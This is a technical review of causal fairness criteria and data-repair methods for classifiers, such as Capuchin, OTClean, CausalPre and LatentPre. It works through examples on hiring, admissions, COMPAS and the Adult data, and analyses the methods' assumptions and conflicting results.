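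From what they call the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. They use "proxy" more narrowly than most authors, for an attribute such as a name that the protected attribute influences and that the user has decided should not affect the decision. There is no proxy discrimination if, for all values p and p′ of the proxy P,

Pr(O = o | do(P = p)) = Pr(O = o | do(P = p′)).

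One reason to intervene on proxies is that it is hard to say what changing a person's race or sex would mean, while anyone can change the name on a CV. Suppose a name interviewers associate with women lowers an applicant's interview score by 5 points. A predictor that sees the name can add the 5 points back. In general, if the proxy adds βP to a score X, the predictor should use X − βP. The user needs to know β, which here is the direct effect of the name. Comparing the average scores of people with different names won't necessarily give the right value, because sex may also affect the score in other ways.

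Salimi and colleagues object that this criterion fails to detect discrimination at the college with two biased departments. If we treat sex as its own proxy, the admission rate is 1/4 under both interventions. The objection applies only to the group version of the criterion. Kilbertus and colleagues also define an individual version, which detects the discrimination by comparing the effect of the proxy among people with the same other attributes. Their test for unresolved discrimination detects it too, because the causal graph has an arrow directly from sex to the decision.

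**Counterfactual fairness.** Let O(s) be the decision a person would receive if S were s. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for anyone with attributes x who actually belongs to group s, and for any other group s′,

Pr(O(s) = o | X = x, S = s) = Pr(O(s′) = o | X = x, S = s).

Both sides describe the same kind of person and differ only in the imagined group. To calculate the right-hand side, the analyst first uses what we know about the person to infer unobserved background factors, such as talent. The analyst then changes S in the model, keeps those factors fixed, and works out the new attributes and decision. For a qualified woman who applied to department A, changing her sex doesn't alter her qualifications or choice of department, but it changes the decision from rejection to admission, so the college fails the test.

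A predictor based only on attributes that the protected attribute doesn't affect always passes. But there may be few of these, and deleting the protected attribute is no substitute. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they don't drive more aggressively. An insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges them. In a simple linear version, let X be the preference for red, S race, U aggressiveness and Y the accident rate, with

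X = αS + βU and Y = γU.

A regression on both colour (X) and race (S) predicts (γ/β)(X − αS), which equals γU, where U is aggressiveness. Including race lets the insurer subtract race's influence on colour and charge only for aggressiveness.

Kusner and colleagues also tried to predict the first-year grades of 21,790 US law students. They assumed that race and sex influenced every available score, so they had no unaffected attribute to use. One of their models inferred each student's underlying knowledge from the scores, and its typical prediction error was 0.929. Another subtracted the estimated effects of race and sex from earlier grades and entrance exam results and used what was left, with an error of 0.918. A model that used all the attributes, including race and sex, had an error of 0.873, and one that left out only race and sex had an error of 0.894. The fair models lost little accuracy,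 but their fairness depends on the assumed causes. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments generally cannot confirm the equations in such a model, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results.

They defend these assumptions by pointing out that criteria based on average effects could allow strong discrimination against half of the people if the other half were strongly favoured. Justifiable fairness reduces this problem by holding recorded attributes fixed, but unrecorded attributes can still hide such discrimination. In an example adapted from a more abstract one by Salimi and colleagues, one admissions officer accepts only women and another accepts only men. Each reads a random half of the files, and the records don't show who read which. Women and men each have a 50% chance of admission, so the process is interventionally fair.

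It also satisfies the formula for counterfactual fairness, which compares only probabilities. Kusner and colleagues mention a stricter version, which requires each person's actual and counterfactual decisions to be identical. Salimi and colleagues write that a stricter version also fails to detect the problem, but the formula that Kusner and colleagues give for it does detect the problem, because changing an applicant's sex while keeping the same officer always reverses the decision.

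**Path-specific fairness.** The original definition of counterfactual fairness does not let the user declare any attribute admissible. If women apply to more competitive departments, it counts the resulting rejections as unfair, even if the user considers the choice of department legitimate. Nabi and Shpitser let the user mark particular causal paths as disallowed and limit how large an effect along them may be.

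In the simplest case, only the direct path from S to O is disallowed. Let M be the attributes on the allowed paths, such as the qualifications on a CV, and let M(0) be the values they would take if S were 0. The direct effect is

E[O(1, M(0))] − E[O(0, M(0))],

where E is the average over everyone. If 0 means female and 1 means male, this is how much the hiring rate would change if the employer treated everyone as a man while their CVs stayed as they would be for women. Nabi and Shpitser connect this to a 1996 US appeals court ruling. The court asked whether the employer would have acted in the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex and everything else had been the same.

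They applied the method to COMPAS, where they allowed race to influence the prediction through prior convictions but not directly. In their unrestricted model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3 along the direct path. When they required this ratio to lie between 0.95 and 1.05, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%. Deleting race from the model reduced accuracy further, to 64.0%.

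An average over everyone can still hide discrimination. In the college with two biased departments, treating all applicants as men rather than women helps the quarter who are qualified and applied to A and hurts the quarter who are qualified and applied to B, so the average direct effect is zero. To detect the discrimination, the analyst has to calculate the effect separately for each department.

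The effect along a path may also be impossible to calculate. If an unrecorded factor influences both the CV and the hiring decision, it may be impossible to tell from the data how much of a gap is direct. Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring that factor, or limiting the combined effect along a larger set of paths for which it can be calculated. The second option works only if the combined effect is at least as big as the disallowed one, for example because all the paths push in the same direction. They reject deleting arrows until the calculation becomes possible, because fairness in a false model doesn't guarantee fairness in the real world.

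*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) applies the idea to individuals. It calls a decision fair if the person would have received the same decision had their protected attribute differed only along the unfair paths. If the user considers every path unfair, this type of criterion becomes counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) explains.

A user can make finer distinctions by judging paths than by labelling attributes. For example, a user could accept the direct influence of sex on the choice of department but reject its influence through hobbies that steer people towards certain departments. Someone who marks the department as admissible has to accept both. Judging paths takes more work, however. With ten attributes between S and O, and an arrow from each variable to every later one, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 directed paths to judge,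 compared with ten attributes to label. Kilbertus and colleagues call judging every path tedious and argue that labelling attributes covers most relevant cases.

Even a complete list of allowed and disallowed paths doesn't guarantee that a suitable predictor exists. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) studies predictors that remove the effect along a disallowed path and preserve the effect along an allowed one. When the disallowed effect is direct, such a predictor exists only if the two attributes do not interact in producing the label. For example, suppose age is disallowed, experience is allowed, and each extra year of experience raises the chance of being hired more for younger applicants than for older ones. No predictor could then preserve the effect of experience while ignoring age.

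## How does a causal repair change the data?

The simplest way to build a justifiably fair classifier is to delete the protected and inadmissible columns and train on the admissible ones, leaving their values unchanged. A hiring classifier might then use each applicant's department but not their sex or hobbies. Deleting only the sex column would leave the inadmissible proxies in the data.

Salimi and colleagues give two reasons for repairing the records instead of deleting inadmissible columns. Deleting even one can reduce accuracy, and an organization that publishes its data may have to include every column, so classifiers that others train on the data can learn the discrimination in it.

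The second reason is stronger. Once a repair fully enforces the independence condition, a reasonable classifier bases its decisions only on the admissible attributes. Except by chance, it can't be more accurate than the best classifier trained on those attributes alone. So this kind of repair can give better accuracy than deleting the other attributes only if it leaves some of the forbidden dependence in place.

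### What the counts must look like

Capuchin, the repair system of Salimi and colleagues, adds and deletes records. It works separately on each group of people who have the same admissible attributes. Suppose the department is the only admissible attribute, and ten people applied to one department:

| | Hired | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 4 | 1 |
| Women | 2 | 3 |

Sex and label are independent in this group if men and women have the same ratio of hires to rejections. One row of the table is then a multiple of the other, so the table has rank one. Salimi and colleagues show that their condition holds exactly when every group's table has rank one. A two-by-two table has rank one when the products of its two diagonals are equal. Here the products are 4 × 3 = 12 and 1 × 2 = 2, so the group needs a repair. If the data include inadmissible attributes, the table has a row for every combination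 of sex and those attributes, such as women with a technical hobby.

Many rank-one tables lie close to the original, and which one is closest depends on how we measure distance.

| | Men hired | Men rejected | Women hired | Women rejected | Hiring rate for each sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 80% and 40% |
| Independent coupling | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Matrix factorization | 3.34 | 2.07 | 2.79 | 1.72 | 62% |
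| Fewest edits | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| MaxSAT encoding (one solution) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 50% |

**Independent coupling** multiplies each row total by each column total and divides by the size of the group. A group of five men and five women with six hires gets 5 × 6 / 10 = 3 hired men, and its totals stay the same. Reweighing does the same calculation once for the whole dataset, while coupling repeats it for each combination of admissible attributes.

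**Matrix factorization** searches for the rank-one table with the smallest sum of squared differences from the original. That sum is 3.82 here, compared with 4 for coupling. Its entries are rarely whole numbers, so they serve as proportions for building the new table.

The third option is to minimize the number of records added or deleted, which is how Salimi and colleagues define a minimal repair. Coupling takes four edits, deleting a hired man and a rejected woman and adding a rejected man and a hired woman. The minimum is three edits. If we add one rejected man and delete two rejected women, four of six men and two of three women are hired, which is two thirds of each.

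The three-edit repair changes a group of five men and five women to six men and three women. This matters because Salimi and colleagues' proof that fairness carries over to new data requires the repair to preserve the mix of protected and inadmissible attributes in each group. Coupling always preserves this mix, but Salimi and colleagues say their other two methods do so only approximately, which makes the guarantee slightly weaker.

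### The MaxSAT encoding

Capuchin searches for a minimal repair by translating the task into a MaxSAT problem. A MaxSAT solver assigns "true" or "false" to variables so that every hard clause and as many soft clauses as possible hold. Each variable stands for a record that the repaired table might contain, and is true if the table contains it.

Identical records need separate variables, so Capuchin numbers the copies. The ten applicants become hired men 1 to 4, rejected man 1, hired women 1 and 2, and rejected women 1 to 3. The hard clauses enforce a multivalued dependency, a rule from database theory. In this example, it requires every numbered man or woman in the repaired group to appear with every label in that group. If hired man 2 and rejected man 1 are both in the table, for instance, one hard clause requires rejected man 2 to be there too.

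The soft clauses keep the repair close to the original data. Ten of them penalize deleting existing records, and four penalize adding missing ones. The missing records are rejected men 2, 3 and 4 and hired woman 3. The solver has to break at least four soft clauses. For each missing record, it must either add that record or delete the one with the same number and the other label, unless it removes one label from the whole group. Removing all the rejections also breaks four.

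In the extended version of their paper, Salimi and colleagues state as a theorem that this procedure produces a minimal repair. The ten applicants are a counterexample, since the procedure makes four edits when three are enough. Independence requires only that men and women have equal hiring rates, but the encoding requires as many hires as rejections for each sex, unless one label disappears. If we numbered the copies by label instead of by sex, the encoding would require as many men as women with each label, and the repair would still take four edits.

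The repair in the paper's worked example isn't minimal either. It makes three edits to a table of eight records, although deleting both copies of one record would have been enough. The conference version by Salimi and colleagues omits the theorem but still describes the method as computing a minimal repair. The repaired data satisfy the independence condition, so the error affects how much information the repair destroys but not whether the result is fair.

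Salimi and colleagues also state that finding the best repair is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They derive this from a proof about non-negative matrix factorization in general. But the repair needs only the rank-one case, which standard linear algebra solves quickly when distance is the sum of squared differences. Minimizing the number of edits is a different problem and may well be hard, but that doesn't follow from their proof.

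In practice, group size matters more because the encoding creates a hard clause for every pair of candidate records in a group. A group with 10,000 candidates produces about 100 million clauses. MaxSAT therefore suits data with many admissible attributes and small groups, while coupling and factorization work better when a few admissible attributes create large groups. Users can also give the solver only a small fraction of the hard clauses, which produces a partial repair that Salimi and colleagues call MS(Soft).

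### Changing the inadmissible attributes

Pirhadi, Moslemi and colleagues (2024), in *OTClean*, take a different approach to fairness. They leave the label, the protected attribute and the admissible attributes alone, and change the inadmissible attributes until

S ⊥ I given A.

After the repair, the inadmissible attributes carry no information about sex among people with the same admissible attributes. The analyst trains the classifier without the sex column, so its decisions can't depend on sex within such a group.

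OTClean chooses the changes using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the smallest total change. The user sets how much each change from one kind of record to another counts. Suppose that four of the five men in a group list a technical hobby and two of the five women do. Equalizing these rates takes two changes, for example giving a technical hobby to two of the three women without one. If those three women have identical records, a rule that always changes identical records in the same way can't change exactly two of them. OTClean therefore produces probabilities, which would give each of the three a two-thirds chance of a change. A transport plan is the full list of these probabilities.

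This method can outperform deletion even when it fully enforces its condition, because the classifier can still use any information hobbies carry about the label apart from sex. But new applicants' records must go through the same random changes, so two applicants with identical records can receive different decisions. The plan also depends on sex, so it may give a technical hobby to a woman without one but not to a man without one. Changing only an applicant's sex, while keeping the department and original hobby fixed, can change the chance of being hired. The process as a whole therefore isn't justifiably fair, although its decisions are independent of sex among people with the same admissible attributes.

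The exact calculation is difficult because the independence condition multiplies unknown probabilities together. In Pirhadi and colleagues' tests on Adult, the exact method ran out of memory even on the smallest version of the problem. Their faster algorithm, FastOTClean, alternates between two tasks:

1. It starts from a guess at a table that satisfies the condition and finds a low-cost plan for turning the data into that table. A term that rewards spreading the changes over many records makes this step fast, because the algorithm can solve it by repeatedly rescaling rows and columns.
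2. It replaces the guess with the nearest table that satisfies the condition, measured from where the plan now sends the records, and returns to the first step until the guess stops changing.

The algorithm always converges, but not necessarily to the repair that changes the data least. Its memory use depends on the number of different records possible, not the number of people in the data. With six attributes in the condition, repairing the Adult dataset took about 20 minutes, compared with about one minute for Capuchin's coupling and factorization methods.

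### Redrawing the whole table

CausalPre, the method of Zheng and colleagues, builds a new table by drawing records from an estimated distribution:

P(all attributes except the label) × P(label given the admissible and additional attributes).

The first factor keeps the relationships among the attributes as they were, including any between sex and occupation. The second gives each new record a favourable label at the rate found among people with the same admissible and additional attributes. Each of our ten applicants would have a 60% chance of a favourable label, which produces counts of 3, 2, 3 and 2 on average. Without additional attributes, CausalPre aims at the same distribution as independent coupling but estimates it in a new way.

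Estimating it directly is impossible for wide tables. Twenty attributes with ten values each can combine in 10²⁰ ways. CausalPre therefore works with small, overlapping sets of attributes:

1. It measures how much each pair of attributes reveal about each other.
2. It groups strongly related attributes into sets of limited size, then extends each set with a few attributes from another, so that the sets form a tree.
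3. It adds a set that contains the label and the admissible or additional attributes most strongly related to it.
4. It draws values for the first set, then for each later set given the attributes they share.

For example, it might draw age and marital status together, then education and occupation given age, then working hours given occupation. Any link between marital status and working hours that doesn't run through age or occupation would disappear. Zheng and colleagues prove that choosing the best sets is NP-hard, so they use a greedy method that makes the best available choice at each step.

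In the main tests on Adult and COMPAS, the size limits allowed one set to hold every attribute except the label. Dividing the attributes into smaller sets mattered only for the third dataset, Census-KDD, which has more columns. When smaller sets were tried on Adult, predictions became slightly less accurate and measured discrimination fell. One likely reason is that conditioning the label on many attributes leaves many people alone in their group. A group of one has rank one whatever its label, so an exact repair leaves that label unchanged. A classifier that generalizes across groups can then still learn the discrimination, a weakness that coupling shares.

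A variant called CausalPre+ mixes the fair distribution with the original one. On COMPAS, Zheng and colleagues found a useful compromise by giving the fair distribution a weight of 83% to 95%, depending on the classifier. On Adult and Census-KDD, even a weight of 99% could leave some discrimination.

**FairPFN** needs neither a causal graph nor a sorting of the attributes. It adapts TabPFN, a neural network that, according to *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026), learned from millions of synthetic tables and needs no retraining for a new table. Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (*FairPFN*, 2025) generated its training data from about 1.5 million random causal models. Each dataset had two sets of labels, one with the effects of the protected attribute and one without them. The network learned to predict the labels without those effects from data that contained only the labels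 with them.

FairPFN changes predictions but not the records, although Robertson and colleagues suggest that a future version could also repair data. It handles one binary protected attribute and removes its total effect, so the user can't declare any variable admissible. In the Berkeley admissions example, it would aim to remove even the influence of sex that passes through the choice of department.

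### Measuring the discrimination that remains

Studies of these repairs usually report the ratio of observational discrimination (ROD), which Salimi and colleagues introduced. For people with admissible attributes a, it divides one group's odds of a favourable decision by the other's:

ROD(a) = [P(O = 1 given S = 0, a) / P(O = 0 given S = 0, a)] ÷ [P(O = 1 given S = 1, a) / P(O = 0 given S = 1, a)].

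If a classifier copied the labels of the ten applicants, the men's odds would be 4 to 1 and the women's 2 to 3, so the ROD would be 6. An ROD of 1 means equal odds. Papers often rescale the ROD so that 0 means no discrimination.

ROD compares people much as conditional statistical parity does, so it can raise the same false alarm. In department B of College II, the odds of admission are 40 to 50 for men and 10 to 40 for women. The ROD is therefore 3.2, even though the department admitted every qualified applicant and no one else.

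Results also depend on how a study combines the groups. Salimi and colleagues use methods from medical statistics that pool the odds ratios. In College I, the ROD is 16 in department A and 1/16 in department B, and the pooled value is exactly 1, so pooling would hide the discrimination their fairness criterion was designed to catch. Pirhadi and colleagues, like Zheng and colleagues, average the ratios before taking a logarithm. The average for College I is about 8, which reveals the problem, but this method gives a group of three people as much weight as a group of 3,000.

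### What the first tests found

Salimi and colleagues trained and tested three kinds of classifier on the Adult dataset, using five-fold cross-validation. They repaired only the training data, so the test data still contained the original discrimination.

All of Capuchin's methods reduced the ROD. The partial MaxSAT repair removed almost half of the measured discrimination and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Overall, the repairs reduced discrimination about as much as deleting the sex and marital-status columns did, but kept accuracy much higher. Salimi and colleagues attribute the extra accuracy to enforcing the condition only approximately, which is the only way such a repair can be more accurate than deletion. In most cases, the remaining discrimination was not statistically significant, and it generally favoured women.

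In the COMPAS experiments, prior convictions, charge severity and age counted as admissible, and the repairs were meant to remove only the direct influence of race. Factorization and coupling did better than MaxSAT, and some repairs even improved accuracy by preventing the classifier from fitting quirks of the training data.

They also used ROD to audit the COMPAS scores themselves. Among defendants with similar prior convictions and charges, white defendants' odds of reoffending were 0.7 to 0.9 times those of Black defendants, but their odds of a high risk score were only 0.3 to 0.5 times as high. The scores exaggerated the difference between the groups by a factor of about two.

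Zheng and colleagues judged Capuchin much less favourably. They compared its MaxSAT and factorization methods with OTClean and CausalPre on Adult, COMPAS and Census-KDD, and again repaired only the training data in most of their tests. They measured prediction quality by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random person with a favourable label above a random person with an unfavourable one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They called a result invalid if the ROD was higher than without repair, or if the AUC was lower than after deleting the protected and inadmissible columns.

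Capuchin's methods were often invalid by this standard, and only CausalPre consistently gave valid results. On Adult, its AUC was on average 1.67% higher than that of Capuchin's factorization method, with similar or less discrimination. On Census-KDD, it reduced the ROD by 59% to 77%, depending on the classifier, while the AUC fell by less than 0.7%. On COMPAS, it performed about as well as OTClean.

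CausalPre was also faster. It processed the 196,130 rows and 28 columns of Census-KDD within two minutes, while Capuchin's MaxSAT method had not finished after eight hours. OTClean exhausted the machine's 256 gigabytes of memory on both Adult and Census-KDD. On synthetic tables with 60 million rows, Capuchin's factorization method ran out of memory at 20 attributes, while CausalPre handled 70.

### Why the results disagree

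The two papers tested different repairs. Capuchin's best result on Adult came from a partial repair, while Zheng and colleagues attribute the poor results in their tests to strict independence constraints that remove too much data. A complete repair could also fail their standard by chance, because it should perform about as well as deletion, and an AUC slightly below the cutoff would make it invalid.

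Zheng and colleagues also had to adapt Capuchin, because it has no category for additional attributes. They set those columns aside and repaired the rest of the table. They then filled the columns back in using their relationship to the other attributes and the label in the original data, which can bring discrimination back.

For example, suppose two men and two women among our ten applicants were qualified, and the manager hired all four plus two of the three unqualified men. Coupling gives each sex three hires and two rejections. In the original data, every hired woman was qualified but only half of the hired men were. Refilling the qualifications column at the same rates makes all three hired women qualified and leaves half of the hired men unqualified. In the new table, 43% of unqualified men are hired, but no unqualified women are. A classifier that sees sex and qualifications can learn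 this double standard. Listing qualifications as admissible would have avoided the problem but made the groups smaller.

OTClean's memory problem depends on how finely the analyst divides the attributes. Pirhadi and colleagues used a version of Adult with an average of 5.4 values per attribute, and Zheng and colleagues used one with 13.3. Six attributes with 5 values each have 15,625 possible combinations, while six with 13 values each have 4.8 million, and the transport plan has to cover pairs of combinations. Zheng and colleagues also replaced the condition in one of their two versions of OTClean with Capuchin's, so that they could leave the test data unchanged.

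Pirhadi and colleagues' tests partly support the unfavourable view of Capuchin, although Salimi co-wrote both papers. On Adult and COMPAS, classifiers trained on OTClean's repairs were at least as fair as those trained on Capuchin's and had a higher AUC. On one of the two datasets, Capuchin's MaxSAT method had an AUC of exactly 0.5 in every run. Pirhadi and colleagues don't explain why, but an encoding that left every group with equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable labels would have this effect.

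Zheng and colleagues compared CausalPre with two of Capuchin's methods but not with the third, independent coupling, which aims at the same distribution as CausalPre when there are no additional attributes. Their results therefore can't show how much of CausalPre's advantage over Capuchin comes from how it estimates that distribution and how much comes from which Capuchin methods they tested.

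## What does a causal repair take for granted?

If a complete causal repair works as intended, mistakes about the causal graph or the sample can make the classifier's decisions inaccurate but can't bring back the forbidden influence. Repairs that allow better predictions than deleting the protected and inadmissible columns rely more on their assumptions, because they leave some dependence in place or use extra information treated as legitimate.

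### The classifier and its future cases

Salimi and colleagues assume that the classifier is "reasonable", meaning that it reproduces the outcome rates in the repaired records for every combination of inputs. Without some such assumption, no repair could guarantee a fair classifier, since a classifier could ignore its training data and reject all women.

A more realistic failure occurs when the model is too simple. Suppose age is admissible, and a repaired table gives young and old applicants a 20% chance of being hired and middle-aged applicants an 80% chance, regardless of sex. Half of the men and 20% of the women are middle-aged, and the rest of each sex are split equally between young and old. If a model fits a straight line across the three age bands, the line is flat because the rates rise and then fall by the same amount. The model can still reduce its error by using sex, so it predicts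 a 50% chance for every man and 32% for every woman. The classifier therefore discriminates even though the records satisfied the fairness condition. Using a more flexible model or deleting the sex column would avoid this.

The proof that fairness carries over to new data also assumes that, among people with the same admissible attributes, the new data contain the same mix of protected and inadmissible attributes as the repaired data. Salimi and colleagues argue that training and test data usually come from the same population, so the mix should match in large samples.

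A change in the mix of applicants would do no harm if the classifier really ignored everything except the admissible attributes. The danger comes from combinations of attributes that rarely or never appear in the repaired records. Suppose only two of 500 engineering applicants were women with a technical hobby. Mistakes about them would barely affect the measured discrimination, but would matter a great deal if a recruitment drive later made such women a fifth of all applicants.

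### Causes that nobody recorded

Salimi and colleagues also assume that every independence the causal graph implies holds in the data. This assumption can fail if an unrecorded factor influences several attributes. A repair can also go wrong if the decision itself has an unrecorded cause.

Suppose an engineering department hires every applicant with a professional licence and nobody else, but the table doesn't record licences. If 60% of the male applicants and 30% of the female applicants have one, their hiring rates differ by 30 percentage points. With equal numbers of men and women, independent coupling would give everyone a 45% chance of a favourable label. If the licence is a legitimate requirement, the repair has replaced a sensible rule with randomly assigned labels.

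An unrecorded cause can also hide discrimination. Suppose 40% of the men and 80% of the women have a licence, and the manager hires every licensed man but only half of the licensed women. The manager then hires 40% of each sex, so the data satisfy the condition and the repair changes nothing. The best remedy in both cases is to record licences.

### Records that leave people out

A table can also omit people in a way that depends on their attributes, which is called selection bias. Salimi and colleagues left this problem for future work. *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (Zhu, Sabri and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with nine invented people, six of whom appear in police records. A rule that labels young people and armed robbers as high-risk classifies all six correctly but misclassifies the other three. Across all nine, it identifies all three high-risk Black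 people but only one of the two high-risk white people, so it violates equalized odds, which nobody could discover from the six records alone.

Their method bounds how unfair a classifier could be, given what we know about how the data were collected. A "possible repair" is any larger dataset that contains the existing records and agrees with that knowledge. The "consistent range" runs from the classifier's lowest to its highest unfairness across all possible repairs. The method uses a formula to compute an upper bound on that unfairness, so it doesn't need to build the datasets.

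Suppose that only race and neighbourhood determine whether the police record someone. Within each combination of race and neighbourhood, the rates in the records then match those in the population. What we don't know is how many people of each race live in each neighbourhood. Suppose a classifier gives these rates of favourable decisions:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 70% | 50% |
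| Black people | 60% | 40% |

In the worst case for Black people, all white people live in the north and all Black people live in the south, so the gap is at most 70 − 40 = 30 points. If a census shows that 80% of white people and 30% of Black people live in the north, the overall rates are 66% and 46%, and the gap is exactly 20 points. If the user designates some attributes as admissible, the method repeats the calculation for each combination of their values and averages the results.

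Zhu and colleagues add the upper bound to the penalty that a learning algorithm minimizes, so their method changes the training process rather than the data. They report that models trained this way with limited outside data outperformed existing methods that had complete information about the population. Without any outside data, the guarantee can be restrictive, because to rule out a gap in either direction the classifier must give both races the same rate in every neighbourhood, even if neighbourhood is relevant to the decision.

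Selection bias doesn't always make a classifier unfair. Zhu and colleagues prove that, if data on the whole population would have produced a fair classifier, selection makes it unfair only under two conditions:

- The label itself influences who gets into the data.
- So does the protected attribute, or another attribute that is still linked to it once the admissible attributes are known.

Hospital records used to predict illness can meet both conditions, because illness brings people to hospital and barriers to care keep some racial groups away. The result assumes unlimited data and a classifier that makes the best possible use of it.

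### Choosing the admissible attributes

Better data could resolve many of these problems, but can't determine which attributes should be admissible. Choosing those attributes is the main value judgement in a causal repair.

Suppose schools steer girls away from engineering, so 80% of a firm's male applicants but only 20% of its female applicants apply to the engineering department, which hires half of its applicants. Everyone else applies to a department that hires 20%. Both departments ignore sex, but the firm hires 44% of the men and 26% of the women. If the choice of department is admissible, there is nothing to repair. If no attribute is admissible and there are equal numbers of men and women, coupling would give everyone a 35% chance of a favourable label. The data and the causal graph are the same in both cases.

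A causal repair allows every influence of the protected attribute that passes through an admissible attribute, including the effects of earlier discrimination. In their COMPAS experiment, Salimi and colleagues treated prior convictions as admissible while acknowledging that race might influence them. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, some of the racial difference in convictions reflects policing rather than behaviour, and the repair still lets that part affect the prediction.

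Declaring every other attribute admissible allows every indirect effect of the protected attribute. Justifiable fairness then requires only that changing the protected attribute does not change the outcome when every other attribute stays fixed. Salimi and colleagues used this setting when they compared Capuchin with two parity repairs, so Capuchin removed only the direct effects of sex and race.

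Knowing how the data were collected can narrow the disagreement. In the Adult data, the income recorded for married people is their household's, and more of the men than the women are married. So even someone who doesn't think employers discriminate by marital status has a reason to treat it as inadmissible.

Defenders of causal repair can reply that group parity rests on a similar but less open judgement, since under demographic parity every gap is unacceptable, whatever its cause. A list of admissible attributes is at least public, so others can challenge it. A firm could also repeat the analysis with several lists and report how much the result changes. In the example above, the gap to be explained is 0 or 18 points, depending on the list.

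### LatentPre and partly legitimate attributes

Some attributes mix legitimate and illegitimate information. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, published in March 2026 by the team behind CausalPre, introduces a repair called LatentPre for such cases. In one of its examples, a lender wants to predict defaults, with race as the protected attribute and wealth as an admissible one. Zip code is ambiguous because it predicts race but also carries information about the local economy. If a factory that employs most of a town is about to close, the zip code indicates a risk that an applicant's current wealth doesn't yet reflect.

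The other example concerns a missing attribute. A university wants to predict which scholarship applicants will succeed. The protected attribute is socioeconomic status, and test scores are inadmissible because richer students can pay for preparation and repeat attempts. A high score from a poor student may indicate resilience, which the table doesn't record. Existing repairs discard this information along with the scores.

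LatentPre adds an unrecorded attribute, L, which has a small number of possible values. L stands for local economic conditions in the first example and resilience in the second. It influences the label and some of the inadmissible attributes, but the model assumes that it is independent of the protected attribute. The repair has five steps:

1. Find the inadmissible attributes that appear to affect the label directly. The method tests whether their link to the label survives when up to two other attributes are known.
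2. Remove every arrow from the protected and inadmissible attributes to the label.
3. Divide the attributes found in step 1 into two sets that reveal as little as possible about each other, and remove any direct links between the sets.
4. Add L, with arrows to both sets and to the label.
5. Estimate the probabilities in this model, draw a new table from them, and leave L out of it.

The new labels therefore depend on L and the admissible and additional attributes.

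**Identifiability.** The two sets in step 3 are necessary because nobody observes L. A model is identifiable if the observed data allow only one set of values for its unknown probabilities. Suppose L and each observed attribute have two possible values. If zip code and default are the only observed attributes, the model has five unknowns: how common L is, and the probability of each attribute for each value of L. The data provide only three independent numbers, so many sets of values would fit equally well. With a third attribute, the model has seven unknowns and the data provide seven independent numbers.

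The paper proves that three groups of clues are enough, except in rare cases, if they are independent of each other once L and the remaining attributes are known, and if L doesn't have too many possible values. Even then, the data can't show which value of L means "resilient". The proof doesn't cover a table in which zip code is the only inadmissible attribute, because the method can't divide one attribute into two sets.

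LatentPre estimates its probabilities with expectation-maximization, which starts from random guesses and alternates between two steps. The first step uses the current probabilities to estimate how likely each person is to have each value of L. The second treats these estimates as fractional counts and recalculates the probabilities. The algorithm stops when the fit hardly improves or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds, which was 800 in the paper's experiments.

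For example, suppose half of poor students and half of rich students are resilient. Among poor students, 40% of the resilient ones and 10% of the others get a high score. Among rich students, the figures are 80% and 60%. Based on the score alone, a poor student with a high score has a 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80% chance of being resilient, and a rich one has a 57% chance. The next step would count the poor student as 0.8 of a resilient student and 0.2 of a non-resilient one. The full calculation also uses the label and the other set of attributes.

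The fairness guarantee can also fail in this example. Suppose 90% of resilient students succeed and 45% of the others do. Among students with a high score, 81% of the poor ones and 71% of the rich ones then succeed. The finished table omits L, so a reasonable classifier that uses both status and score will learn this difference. Changing a student's status while holding the score fixed then changes the prediction. This violates justifiable fairness, which also covers comparisons that hold inadmissible attributes such as the score fixed.

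The cause is another collider, the score, which both status and resilience influence. Deleting the status column doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier would then favour everyone with a high score, most of whom are rich. A classifier that gives poor students more credit for the same score isn't justifiably fair either, though a user might welcome it.

The researchers simulated ambiguity by moving randomly chosen useful attributes to the inadmissible category, and absence by deleting such attributes. They changed one attribute each in Adult and COMPAS, and six in Census-KDD. The table compares LatentPre with training on the original data.

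| Dataset | Ambiguous: fall in discrimination | Ambiguous: loss of AUC | Missing: fall in discrimination | Missing: loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80% | 0.2% | 75% | 0.4% |
| COMPAS | 46% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Census-KDD | 77% | 4.2% | 83% | 2.6% |

LatentPre predicted better than Capuchin, OTClean and CausalPre in both situations. On Census-KDD with ambiguous attributes, its AUC was 2.2% higher than the best alternative's. On Adult, allowing L to take several values raised the AUC by 14.7% with an ambiguous attribute and by 3.7% with a missing one, compared with allowing only one value, which is the same as leaving L out.

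These results show that LatentPre can recover useful information, but not that it can separate the legitimate part of an attribute like zip code from the rest, because the chosen attributes had originally counted as acceptable.

LatentPre assumes that L is independent of sex and race, and constructs it to be so. The paper finds no significant dependence between the estimated L and sex or race in any dataset, but this tests the estimation, not whether the assumption holds in the world. Economic conditions may well be related to race. If the town with the closing factory is mostly Black, for example, an attribute that is independent of race can't fully represent the risk there.

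L is easier to defend as the part of zip code's information about default that is unrelated to race. This interpretation requires no claim about local economies, but we can no longer claim that L measures a real trait such as resilience. The model can still assign the wrong part of the signal to L if it misrepresents how race and L combine to influence zip code.

### Can sex vary while everything else stays the same?

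Causal criteria compare what happens to someone with what would happen if their sex were different and certain other things stayed the same. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that this comparison rests on a mistaken view of what sex is. Causal graphs assume modularity, meaning that each arrow represents a mechanism that could change without affecting the others. But they argue that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what makes it a social category.

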